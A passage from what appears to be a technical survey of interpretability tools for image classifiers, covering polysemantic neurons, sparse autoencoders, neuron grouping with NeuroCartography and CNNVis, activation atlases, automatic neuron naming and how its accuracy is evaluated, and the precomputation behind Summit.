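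Neuron 221 may be polysemantic, or it might detect one complicated property that all three kinds of sentence share. We can't tell which from the top examples, because they show only the neuron's strongest responses.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied this illusion in text and suggest looking for it in images. It could well occur there, since the dataset examples for InceptionV1's channels usually come from ImageNet alone. A channel whose strongest examples are all dogs might respond to something quite different in street scenes or medical scans.

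One precaution against the illusion is to use varied data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons in language models, used a large collection made up of many smaller datasets. Each set of strongest examples it reports came from at least two of those datasets. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

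A class-level tool could also show each channel's strongest patches from the selected class next to its strongest patches from the whole dataset. For a finger channel, this would show what it responds to in tench photographs, even if its top examples overall were sticking plasters. The random selections that Bolukbasi and colleagues used would be even more important here, because tench photographs have a lot in common and ten patches chosen at random might also seem to show a pattern.

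### Replacing neurons with features

Better examples can show that a neuron is polysemantic, but they can't separate its meanings. Researchers try to separate them with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer using a new set of units, usually called features. Ameisen and colleagues used a related technique to get their features for language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains after the original network is finished. It takes a list of activations *x*, such as the 528 channel values at one position in mixed4d, and converts it into a longer list of feature activations *f*. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

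$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices *W<sub>e</sub>* and *W<sub>d</sub>* and the offsets *b<sub>e</sub>* and *b<sub>d</sub>* are what the autoencoder learns. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, so the autoencoder tends to use only a few at a time. λ sets the strength of this second penalty. Each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is the pattern of channel activations that one feature represents. Training normally keeps the columns at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the columns longer and the feature activations smaller.

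A layer with two polysemantic channels shows why the penalty helps. Both channels respond to cat faces, but the first also responds to the fronts of cars and the second to dog faces. A cat face gives activations of (4, 3), a car gives (4, 0) and a dog gives (0, 3). Suppose the autoencoder has a car feature with the pattern (1, 0), a dog feature with the pattern (0, 1) and a cat feature with the pattern (0.8, 0.6).

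The autoencoder can rebuild the cat's activations exactly with either 4 units of the car feature and 3 of the dog feature, for a total of 7, or 5 units of the cat feature alone. The penalty favours the second option, which is also the more sensible description. The autoencoder has found three features in two channels, although the first channel's value is the same for a cat as for a car.

The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too small. With λ at 0.2, the lowest total comes from a cat activation of 4.9 instead of 5. The top-k sparse autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* most active features for each input, but it uses the same *k* for simple and complicated images. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) investigates adding sparsity penalties to top-k autoencoders to make their features more interpretable.

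### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

Sparse autoencoders need only a list of activations, so they can be used on convolutional networks and also on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly exchange information between the patches. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues say that ChannelExplorer's summaries are less suitable for vision transformers because the summaries depend on layers whose channels look like images.

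*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trains autoencoders on three models: a convolutional version of DINOv3, which is an image network; CLIP, which matches images with text and uses a vision transformer; and BLIP2, which also combines images and text. The autoencoders keep 10, 32 or 64 features per image. They work on a single list of numbers for the whole image, so they can't show where in the image a feature occurs.

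The paper also describes a test that would suit class-level tools. It trains a simple classifier on the features, using Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For a given class, it removes the features to which this classifier gives the largest weights and measures the loss of accuracy. It then compares the losses with scores for how monosemantic the features are, to check whether features that look monosemantic to a person are also the ones that matter for the class. Like the classifier experiment Hohman and colleagues proposed, it doesn't test the original network.

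Measuring monosemanticity is difficult. One approach uses a separate network to score the similarity of the images that activate a feature. A feature that mixes cat faces and cars would rightly get a low score. But a feature for stripes might also get a low score if it responded to zebras and deckchairs, even though stripes are a single, easily understood property. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) instead uses labels for the concepts in the data, so it can only evaluate concepts that someone has labelled.

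The features also depend on the training run. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which examines how interpretable these autoencoders are for vision models, cites work showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Two researchers could therefore produce different lists of what the same network uses to recognize tench. InceptionV1's channels may be harder to interpret, but they are the same for everyone who downloads the network.

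Researchers who use features still need to look for subgroups, because counting how often each feature is active in ox photographs would combine muskoxen and bulls. PCX could in principle do both by clustering photographs according to the relevance of their autoencoder features. It uses individual neurons for simplicity, but its formulas also allow other directions in the layer. Dreyer and colleagues describe the choice of the most interpretable directions as an open question.

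The biggest drawback of using features is that there are so many of them. An autoencoder with eight features per channel would turn InceptionV1's 5,488 main channels into 43,904 features. Looking at one picture per unit for ten seconds would take about 15 hours for the channels and 122 hours for the features. Automatic labels would reduce this work, but someone would have to check them.

A single class may need far fewer features. If an autoencoder keeps 32 active features per image, that is about the same as the maximum of 31 channels that Summit records in mixed5b. A class-level tool could count these features as Summit counts channels and show only the most frequent.

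## Grouping and naming thousands of neurons

Showing only the most frequent channels or features works for one class, but not for a whole dataset. A channel that never ranks high for tench may be one of the most important for buses, so a tool that covers all 1,000 classes has to keep most of InceptionV1's 5,488 main channels. Many of these channels respond to similar things. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found over a hundred neurons related to dogs in a version of ResNet-50. Most readers would rather see one group labelled "dogs" than a hundred pictures of fur and ears, so the tool has to find and name such groups.

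The obvious way to find groups is to compare every neuron with every other one, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* neurons, or about 15 million for 5,488 channels. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the 43,904 autoencoder features in the earlier example would form 964 million. Comparing only channels in the same layer leaves 1.9 million pairs in InceptionV1, but overlaying each pair's activation maps for every training image would still take 2.4 trillion comparisons.

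### Neurons that share their strongest images

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) present a tool of the same name that avoids most of this work. Some of them had also built Summit, and they use the new tool to explain the same network. It groups neurons in two passes, and only within a layer.

The first pass looks at which images activate each neuron most. The program takes the highest value in the neuron's activation map for every training image and keeps the 200 images with the highest values. The similarity *s* of two neurons is the Jaccard similarity of their image sets *X<sub>i</sub>* and *X<sub>j</sub>*, meaning the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

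$$s = \frac{|X_i \cap X_j|}{|X_i \cup X_j|}$$

Two neurons that share 100 of their 200 images have 300 distinct images between them, so their similarity is 1/3. If they share 36, the similarity is about 0.1. Two random sets of 200 from 1.28 million images would share only 0.03 images on average, so even a few shared images are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Min-hashing estimates the similarity without comparing the sets directly. Suppose one neuron's top images are A, B and C, and another's are B, C and D. The program shuffles all the images and notes which image from each set comes first. If the order is C, A, D, B, both neurons get C. If it is A, C, B, D, the first neuron gets A and the second gets C. The results match exactly when the first of the four images is one that both neurons share, which happens in half of all possible shuffles. This proportion always equals the Jaccard similarity,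 which here is 2/4.

The program repeats this with many shuffles, so each neuron gets a long list of results. It cuts the list into *b* bands of *r* results each. For every band, it puts neurons with identical results in that band into the same bucket, and it groups two neurons if they share a bucket in at least one band. This method, called locality-sensitive hashing, finds pairs that are likely to be similar without comparing every pair.

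All *r* results in a band match with probability *s<sup>r</sup>*. The chance that none of the *b* bands match is (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*b*</sup>, so the chance that the program groups the two neurons is

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

Park and colleagues use *r* = 3 and *b* = 2,000 in the first pass. At a similarity of 0.1, a single band matches with probability 0.001, but the chance of at least one match across 2,000 bands is about 86%. At a similarity of 0.02 (eight shared images), that chance falls to about 1.6%. The first pass is therefore lenient, but it still separates most neurons that have little in common.

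Hashing probably saves no work on a network of this size. Each neuron needs 6,000 shuffles, and each shuffle looks up the neuron's 200 images, for a total of 1.2 million steps. Comparing those images directly with the lists of all the other neurons in the largest main layer, which has 1,024 channels, would take about 205,000 steps. By this rough count, hashing saves work only when a layer has more than about 6,000 neurons. It would help much more with large autoencoders, which can have millions of features.

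### Neurons that respond in the same place

Two neurons can respond most strongly to the same images while detecting different things. Cars and roads often appear together, so the first pass might put a car neuron and a road neuron in the same group. The second pass separates them by where in the image each one responds.

For each group from the first pass, the program samples up to 100 of the members' top images. It marks every cell where a neuron's activation map is above zero, then computes the Jaccard similarity of the marked cells:

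$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{cells where both maps are positive}}{\text{cells where at least one map is positive}}$$

If one map is positive in four cells and the other is positive in the same four plus one more, their overlap is 0.8. The maps for the car and road neurons would overlap little because the neurons respond to different parts of the photograph.

The second pass also uses hashing but is much stricter, with *r* = 15 and *b* = 20. Two maps with an overlap of 0.9 share a bucket about 99% of the time, while two with an overlap of 0.5 do about 0.06% of the time. However, the program groups two neurons if they share a bucket for at least one of the sampled images. The last column of this table shows how much difference this makes, assuming the overlap is the same in all 100 images and the results are independent.

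| Overlap of the two maps | Chance of a match on one image | Chance of a match on at least one of 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The effective cutoff is therefore closer to 0.6 than to 0.9. One unusual image could also cause two different neurons to be grouped, especially since a cell with a value of 0.01 counts as much as one with a value of 10. If both neurons respond faintly across one entire photograph, their overlap there is 1. A stricter version could require matches on several images.

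Park and colleagues chose these settings mainly by trying ranges of values. They increased *b* until the groups stopped changing, and picked values of *r* that gave groups with coherent image patches. Their examples look sensible, such as a group containing channels 460 and 483 of mixed4c, which both respond to dog faces. Online workers found the groups nearly as coherent as hand-picked ones.

Some separations are debatable. The first pass grouped several curve detectors, but the second split them because they respond to curves at different angles and so in different places. Someone studying how the network builds shapes would want to keep them apart, but a single "curves" group might be better for a short summary of a class.

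To summarize a class, NeuroCartography counts how often each neuron is among the five most active in its layer, then averages the counts of up to ten of the most important neurons in each group. The average can hide a very important neuron. If a group has two neurons with counts of 900 and 100, its average is 500, so it ranks below a single neuron with a count of 600. Showing each group's highest count as well would solve this.

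### A map of related neurons

A group contains neurons that detect the same thing. NeuroCartography also shows which things are related, such as dog faces and furry bodies, using an embedding. The embedding gives every neuron a vector, or list of numbers, so that related neurons have similar vectors. Unlike the groups, the embedding includes neurons from different layers.

The program learns the vectors from pairs of neurons that share a top image. For each image, it lists the neurons that have the image in their top 200, shuffles the list and pairs each neuron with the next one. A list of five neurons therefore gives four pairs instead of the ten possible. Across 5,488 neurons there can be at most about 1.1 million pairs, and the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than to its square.

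Training then adjusts the vectors *V* to minimize

$$J = \sum_{(i,j)} \Big( \ell(V_i \cdot V_j) + \sum_{m=1}^{10} \sum_{u \in \{i,j\}} \ell(-V_u \cdot V_m) \Big), \qquad \ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$$

Here, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *i* and *j* are two neurons that share an image. The first term falls from 0.69 when the product of their vectors is 0 to 0.05 when it is 3, so training pulls the two vectors towards each other. The other terms push both vectors away from those of ten neurons *m*, picked at random from the same layer. Without this push, all the vectors could end up pointing the same way.

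Two neurons can end up close together even if the program never paired them. If it pairs a dog-face neuron with a fur neuron, and the fur neuron with a dog-tail neuron, the face and tail neurons also move closer. But the program also pushes neurons away from randomly chosen ones, which can separate neurons that respond to similar things. In a layer where one neuron in ten responds to dogs, it pushes each dog neuron away from about one other dog neuron per pair.

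UMAP reduces the resulting long vectors to points on a two-dimensional map while keeping neighbours together. In an example by Park and colleagues, an invented user, Sarah, selects a group of dog-face neurons for the Maltese dog class and sees that one of them, channel 734 of mixed4e, is far from the others on the map. Its neighbours there respond to furry bodies and furry heads, so she learns that it still belongs among the dog features.

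The map also revealed a small cluster of neurons far from the rest. These detect watermarks, which can appear on a photograph of anything, so the neurons are often active together but have no strong link to any kind of object. Isolated clusters like this could help find shortcuts such as the copyright tag that one classifier used to recognize horses. But the map doesn't show whether the network uses the watermark for a particular class, and flattening can distort distances, so an isolated cluster is only a reason to look more closely.

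### Switching on a group without a photograph

NeuroCartography also connects the groups through what Park and colleagues call a concept cascade. When the user clicks on a group, the program sets every cell in the activation maps of that group's neurons to 1. It then feeds these maps through the later layers, without using a photograph, and shows which groups become active.

When Park and colleagues switched on a dog-face group in mixed4c, it activated groups for furry dog faces in later layers. These groups were important for the Maltese, but some also belonged to other breeds, such as the beagle, and one responded to bear faces. Starting from a curve detector in one of mixed3b's inner layers, they found more curve detectors in the layers above.

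In Summit's graphs, a path may join connections from different photographs. A cascade avoids this problem because all its activity comes from a single pass through the network. However, no photograph would produce that activity, since a real dog face appears in one part of the image, among other things that may strengthen or suppress the later neurons.

Setting every cell to the same value also removes any pattern within the map. A filter with −1 on the left and +1 on the right gives 0 over a uniform map, except at the borders, so the cascade would miss a later neuron that depends on where a dog face begins or ends. The cascade shows some of what a group can activate, but not what the group activates when the network processes an image of a dog.

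### Grouping by class averages

CNNVis, an earlier tool presented in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016), computes each neuron's average activation for every class, then clusters neurons with similar averages. For a dataset with ten classes, each neuron is represented by ten numbers, however many images there are.

Class averages are simple and fast to compare, but they don't record where in an image a neuron responded. A neuron for dogs' ears and another for dogs' noses might both average 5 for dogs and 0 for trucks, so CNNVis would put them together. NeuroCartography would probably separate them. However, CNNVis's averages use every image, while NeuroCartography uses only each neuron's top 200.

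CNNVis represents each cluster by several neurons close to its centre, though Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, describe it as showing only one. A single representative is easier to read but hides more variety. They explain that earlier diagrams became cluttered beyond several dozen neurons, whereas CNNVis was designed for thousands. CNNVis also groups the layers and bundles the connections. When it combines connections between two clusters, it averages positive and negative weights separately so that they don't cancel out.

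Users can correct the clusters by hand. An expert who worked on CNNVis found a neuron that detected a patch of colour in a cluster of mostly stripe detectors, and dragged it to a cluster of other colour detectors. The averages may not have separated these neurons because the network was trained on only ten classes, and colours and stripes can occur in all of them. Moving a neuron takes seconds, but checking every cluster in a large network would require much of the work that grouping was meant to save.

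### Mapping activations instead of neurons

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* groups the network's responses rather than its neurons. To build an atlas of the layer mixed4c, the program runs a million images through the network and records the layer's activations at one random position in each. This gives a list of about 500 numbers per image, one for each channel. UMAP arranges the million lists on a flat map with similar ones close together. The program lays a grid over the map, averages the lists in each cell and optimizes a picture whose activations match the average.

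An atlas can also cover a single class. The atlas for red fox contains pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The atlas for great white shark contains fins and water, but also something like a baseball. When the researchers pasted part of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to great white shark. They suggest that the network confuses the baseball's red stitching with the shark's open mouth.

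Sampling one position per image makes small features easy to miss. If a hand covers 5 of the 196 positions in a photograph, the program has a 2.6% chance of picking one of them. In a class of 1,300 photographs that all show a hand of this size, about 33 samples would include the hand.

Park and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to trace a point in an atlas back to specific neurons. A cell's average still has one value per channel, so a program could list the strongest channels, but the picture reflects the whole combination. Suppose a cell averages 5 for a channel that detects fur and 5 for one that detects triangles, and its picture shows a pointed ear. Neither channel detects ears by itself, and both may be just as active in other cells whose pictures look quite different. The atlas is useful for seeing what the network detects, but it doesn't show whether a single neuron is responsible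 for the baseball, which someone would need to know before trying to switch that neuron off.

### Names from labelled pixels

All of these tools leave the naming to people. Park and colleagues labelled their groups by hand and suggest automatic labelling as a future improvement.

One of the first automatic methods was Network Dissection. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, start from Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The method treats each neuron as if its job were to find one of these concepts, and checks how well it does:

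1. Run all the images through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people labelled as each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

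$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

In this formula, *M<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the set of pixels that neuron *k* marks in image *x*, and *L<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the set labelled as concept *c*. This is the Jaccard similarity again, but with the pixel counts added up over many images. If a neuron marks 10,000 pixels, people labelled 15,000 pixels as "dog", and 5,000 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

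This threshold is low. In the same example, the neuron would still count as a dog detector if only 1,000 of its 10,000 marked pixels were on dogs, because 1,000/24,000 is just above 0.04. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed how many detectors each network had, but not how the networks ranked. This supports using the threshold to compare networks, but it is weaker evidence that an individual name is right.

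Bau and colleagues also asked online workers to judge the names. The workers saw 15 images, with the regions that most strongly activated a neuron highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The neurons came from AlexNet, an older classifier that Bau and colleagues had trained to recognize places such as kitchens and coasts. The table shows the percentage of names the workers accepted in each layer.

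| Source of the name | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 76 | 83 | 82 | 91 |
| Network Dissection | 37 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 71 |

The automatic names were worst in the first layer, where Broden had few suitable words for the simple patterns that the neurons detected. The test also covered only neurons that people had been able to interpret (194 of 256 in conv5), so the accuracy for all neurons could well be lower.

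Grouping neurons could make their names more accurate. If 71% of names are right and the mistakes are independent, the majority name in a group of five neurons would be right about 85% of the time. But neurons in the same group respond to similar images, so the same mistake may affect several of them and the improvement would be smaller.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name individual neurons at all. When they replaced conv5's 256 neurons with 256 random combinations that contained exactly the same information, Network Dissection matched 80% fewer different concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, found that random directions in BERT produced meaningful lists about as often as neurons did. The results may differ because BERT is a language model and because their annotators looked only at the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly, whereas Network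 Dissection requires a match with human labels over a whole dataset.

The method's main limitation is its vocabulary. If Broden has no label for fingers holding a fish, a neuron that detects that will get a less accurate name or none. People would have to label more images to add the concept.

### Names from language models

Later methods use models that already connect images with words. MILAN was the first to generate descriptions with a language model, a small one trained to describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well a word fits an image, so a researcher needs only a list of words and a set of unlabelled photographs.

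CLIP-Dissect first uses CLIP to score every word in a list against every photograph, then records the neuron's highest activation for each photograph. If the photographs that fit "dog" are also the ones that activate the neuron, "dog" gets a high score as a label for that neuron. Researchers can add "fingers holding a fish" to the list without labelling any photographs. However, CLIP scores whole photographs, so the method can't easily distinguish a neuron that detects the fish from one that detects the fingers or the lake behind them.

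SemanticLens, the method by Dreyer and colleagues, reduces this problem by taking about 30 of the images that activate a neuron most strongly and cropping out the parts that contributed little to the activation. A version of CLIP then converts the crops into vectors, and their average represents the neuron. CLIP also converts text into vectors of the same kind, so users can type "watermark" and find the neurons whose vectors are most similar to the word's vector.

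To name a neuron, SemanticLens measures the similarity between the neuron's vector and the vector for each word in a list, then subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty piece of text. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog", 0.18 to "boat" and 0.20 to the empty text, "dog" scores 0.07 and "boat" scores −0.02. If no word scores above zero, the neuron gets no name.

The unnamed neurons turned out to be useful. When Dreyer and colleagues studied the ox class, they found that some important neurons matching none of their words responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. These often appear in ImageNet's ox photographs, partly because farmers use oxen to plough fields. A tool that had to name every neuron might have mislabelled these as "horns" or "fur".

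In one place, the paper describes one of these neurons, number 179 in the third layer, as a detector of long fur, and in another as a detector of Indian people. This may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both, in which case a single name would be incomplete.

Grouping neurons by name can also put together neurons that the network uses differently. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a fish, which are similar in meaning but would help a classifier recognize different animals. *NeurFlow* (2025) instead separates each neuron's meanings by dividing its examples into groups with similar content. It uses these groups to cluster the neurons and names the clusters automatically. For each class, it then arranges the clusters in a tree that shows how much each one contributes to the next.

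The most recent methods test their own suggestions. MAIA is an agent, a language model that can use tools and choose what to try next. It can look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new ones or edit existing ones. To test whether a neuron detects fingers, it could remove the fingers from a tench photograph and check whether the activation falls. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar approach to neurons in monkeys' visual systems. Researchers can't show a monkey millions of images, so the paper uses a computer model of the animal's neurons to screen them, then generates images to check the descriptions.

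### How accurate the names are

Different methods still give different names to the same neuron. In *LINE*'s comparisons, CLIP-Dissect names one neuron "handset" and INVERT names it "telephone", which means nearly the same thing. For another neuron, the names are "fountains" and "pot", and at most one of those can be a good description.

A name that sounds better may describe a neuron less accurately. LINE's top two suggestions for neuron 64 are "hen" and "feather boa" (a feather scarf), with activation scores of 1.48 and 1.36. LINE summarizes them as "feathers", which seems like a sensible common element, but that description scores only 0.26. The neuron may respond strongly only to a particular kind or arrangement of feathers, which the summary leaves out.

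In most studies with human raters, the raters have judged whether a name fits the images that activate a neuron most strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measures only recall, meaning the share of the neuron's strong responses that the name covers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 photographs show animals, 10 of those 400 show labradors, and a neuron responds only to the labradors. The name "animal" gets a perfect score because it fits all 10 labrador photographs, even though the other 390 animal photographs don't activate the neuron.

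They instead use the correlation between the name and the neuron's activation over all images. If the neuron responds equally to every labrador and to nothing else, "labrador" has a correlation of 1 and "animal" only 0.12.

Somebody has to check every image, and with three raters per image, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that evaluating one name for one neuron would cost about $600. To reduce this, they mostly show raters the images that affect the correlation most, those that strongly activate the neuron and probably contain the concept. They use SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate which images contain it. They then give the oversampled kinds of image less weight in the calculation so that the result isn't biased. This method cuts the number of images raters need to check about 30-fold.

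Mistakes by raters are another problem, because most concepts are rare. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a labrador, a single rater would correctly mark about 9 of them but also wrongly mark about 129 of the others. Taking a majority of three votes would still leave about 46 photographs wrongly marked as showing a labrador.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore take into account how rare the concept is. If they assume that 1% of images contain it, an image with two votes out of three has only a 6% chance of containing it, and an image with all three has a 75% chance. This adjustment makes the ratings about five times as efficient. Together, the two changes reduce the cost of their full study from $108,000 to $720.

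The study compared several methods on two vision models. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron with a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", performed best overall, beating newer methods based on large language models. Two of the study's authors had developed Linear Explanations and had already used correlation to evaluate it, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The result still makes sense, because a sum can describe a neuron with several meanings, and the weights can show that the neuron responds more strongly to dogs than to cats.

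This is hard to combine with results from other papers because studies have used different measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists them, including recall, precision, IoU and correlation. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, as the name "animal" does in the labrador example.

Some benchmarks avoid human raters by testing neurons whose correct names are known. In a classifier's final layer, each neuron stands for one class, so the right name for the tench neuron is "tench". But these neurons need explanation least. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore also measures how reliably a proposed name activates neurons in the layer before, whose correct names are unknown. Its method beats six earlier ones, including Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Some advantage on that measure is expected,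 because the method was designed to check whether a name activates the neuron.

Having a language model do the rating is cheaper. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) generates a description from up to five of a feature's strongest examples, then asks a model whether it also fits other strong examples and some random ones. Adding heatmaps of the regions the model focused on improved the score by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random examples are an easy test, though. If a feature responds only to labradors, the description "dog" will fit all the strong examples and very few of the random ones. Including photographs of other breeds would show that the description is too broad.

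### From a list of names to a hierarchy

Even when the names are accurate, the reader still has thousands of words to sort through. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), short for concept-aligned neurons, arranges them from general to specific. The tool compares one layer from each of two networks.

CAN starts with a list of words and looks them up in WordNet, a database that links words to broader terms. A poodle is a dog, a dog is an animal, and every chain ends at "entity". CAN adds any missing broader terms and uses CLIP-Dissect to score every word, including the new ones, against every neuron. It counts a neuron as detecting a concept if the score is above 0.16. This cutoff comes from a user study, again based on the ten images that most strongly activate each neuron.

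The tool then shows what share of the layer's neurons detects each concept. If 100 out of 2,000 neurons detect dogs, the bar next to "dog" shows 5%. Readers can open the branch to see the breeds. CAN also counts how many concepts each neuron detects, which helps find neurons with several meanings. A high count doesn't always mean a neuron has several meanings, because one that detects poodles may also pass the cutoff for "dog" and "animal". CAN therefore makes a separate chart for each level of the hierarchy.

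In one case study, Li and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet's natural objects and another on its artificial ones. Both networks had neurons that matched "sled dog". In the first, these neurons responded to huskies and similar dogs, mostly in residential areas, while in the second they responded to working dogs together with their sleds. Because the neurons shared a name, the researchers didn't see this difference until they looked at the images.

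Li and colleagues also found names that don't belong in any sensible hierarchy. Many animal neurons matched vague words such as "juvenile" and "female", and some dog neurons matched "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey". They suspect that CLIP learned these from photographs captioned with pets' names. WordNet can make such an error worse. A bailey is also the outer wall of a castle, so a dog neuron with that name could be grouped with buildings.

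Li and colleagues interviewed three people at their own institution, who disagreed about the hierarchy. One worried about how the display divided space between concepts, and another saw the hierarchy mainly as a supplement to the map of neurons. The third, who specialized in explaining neural networks visually, found the hierarchy one of the most useful parts of the tool. This person started with "entity" and opened more specific concepts such as "dogs" only when necessary.

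## Precomputed data and interfaces for exploring many classes

The person who opened "dogs" in CAN's hierarchy did not have to wait, because the program had already scored every word against every neuron. Most class-level tools work this way. Hohman and colleagues report that Summit's computation takes a few minutes per class, so a user looking at 20 classes could easily spend an hour waiting if each were computed on demand. With precomputed data, opening a class only requires loading a small file, but the designers have to decide what to keep before they know what users will want to find out.

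### What to keep from a run

The table shows three ways of storing the results of InceptionV1's nine main layers for the ImageNet training set, at four bytes per number.

| What the tool keeps | Numbers | Size | What users can change without running the network again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 1.6 trillion | 6.3 TB | How to summarize each map, and everything in the rows below |
| Each channel's maximum in each photograph | 7.0 billion | 28 GB | Which photographs form a group, which channels to leave out, and the threshold for counting |
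| One count per class and channel | 5.5 million | 22 MB | Which classes and channels to display or compare |

The counts are small enough to send to a web browser in full, but the maxima are much more flexible, and their 28 GB fits easily on a laptop. If a user wants to split the oxen into muskoxen and bulls, the program can read the maxima for that class (at most 29 MB) and count again for each group, which it could not do from the counts alone.

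Keeping the maxima also reduces the computation needed to fix mistakes. Hohman and colleagues reran their aggregation after finding the five non-semantic channels. With the maxima on disk, they could have redone the activation counts without running the network again. They would still have had to run it again for the connection counts, because Summit derives those from whole activation maps.

Connections take more space than channels. At 300,000 edges per class and 12 bytes per edge (two channel numbers and a count), 1,000 classes need 3.6 GB, but the browser needs only the channels and edges that Summit selects for the current class. People can therefore explore the network on computers that could not have prepared the data, which was the aim of Summit's fifth design challenge.

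### How long a run takes

Hohman and colleagues prepared all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on a workstation with eight GPUs, or at most 86 seconds per class on average. At 30 seconds per class, running PageRank on one class after another takes 8.3 hours. Each class has its own graph, so the workstation's 80 processor cores could work on many classes at once.

NeuroCartography, which groups the neurons of the same network, also took less than 24 hours on this kind of machine. Most of that time went to computing the activation maps for all of ImageNet twice, once to find every neuron's top images and once for the main grouping, at about five hours each. The hashing and the other steps took less than an hour each. Storing the maps instead of recomputing them would have saved little time, because reading 6.3 TB from a disk at 500 MB per second takes 3.5 hours.

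The results describe one network and one dataset. If a developer retrains the network, its channels may detect different things, so the program has to be run again. Comparing ten versions of a network could take up to ten days on Summit's workstation.

Generating the images may take even longer. The steps that Hohman and colleagues list for their 24 hours do not include feature visualizations, and they took Summit's dataset examples from the appendix to the *Feature Visualization* article, which covers the same network. Summit has five optimized images per channel, or 27,440 for the nine layers. At 30 seconds each, these would take 229 GPU hours, more than the 192 that eight GPUs provide in a day. InceptionV1 was convenient because others had already done much of this work.

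Preparing fewer layers is one way to reduce precomputation. Kahng and colleagues learned from engineers at Facebook that they are usually interested in only a few parts of a model, such as the last hidden layer. Their tool, ActiVis, therefore prepares only the parts that the model's developer specifies, and users can request others later. This works less well for a tool like Summit, which traces features through all the layers.

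### An overview of the classes

Summit shows the classes on a map with one dot per class. For the layer the user selects, it uses UMAP to place classes with similar rows of counts close together. The layout for each layer starts from the positions in the previous layer, so a class that moves a long way stands out.

Hohman and colleagues noticed the horsecart class this way. In the early layers, its neighbours are other machines, such as harvesters, threshers and snowploughs. In the middle layers, it is close to bison, wild boar and oxen, and in the last layer it is near the machines again. Its attribution graph contains people, spoked wheels and horses' hips, and eventually horses' bodies with saddles and other gear.

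It is tempting to conclude that the network treats a horsecart first as a machine, then as an animal and then as a machine again. But a class can change neighbours because of quite small differences. Summit measures the similarity of two classes with the cosine of their rows *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the counts have the same proportions and 0 if the classes share no channels. In a layer with only a wheel channel and a horse channel, 60 out of 100 horsecart photographs might count towards the wheel channel and 50 towards the horse channel. If harvesters activate only the wheel channel and oxen only the horse channel, the horsecart has a similarity of 0.77 to the harvester and 0.64 to the ox.

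If the next layer has counts of 50 for wheels and 60 for horses, the two similarities swap and the ox becomes the nearest neighbour. The dot moves from the machines to the animals, even though both layers detect each in at least half of the photographs. The map is good for finding an unusual class, but the attribution graph is better for learning what the network detects in it.

### Finding a class

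Below the map, Summit lists all the classes, sorted by similarity to the selected class. The similarities come directly from the counts, so users can check the map against the list, since UMAP can distort distances. Each entry shows the class's accuracy and a small histogram of the probabilities the network produced for that class's photographs.

Users can search for a class by name or sort the list by accuracy to find the classes on which the network does worst. Neither option would lead them to a class like tench, which the network labels accurately but for an unexpected reason. They would have to know about the problem already or come across it by chance.

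### Comparing classes and filtering a graph

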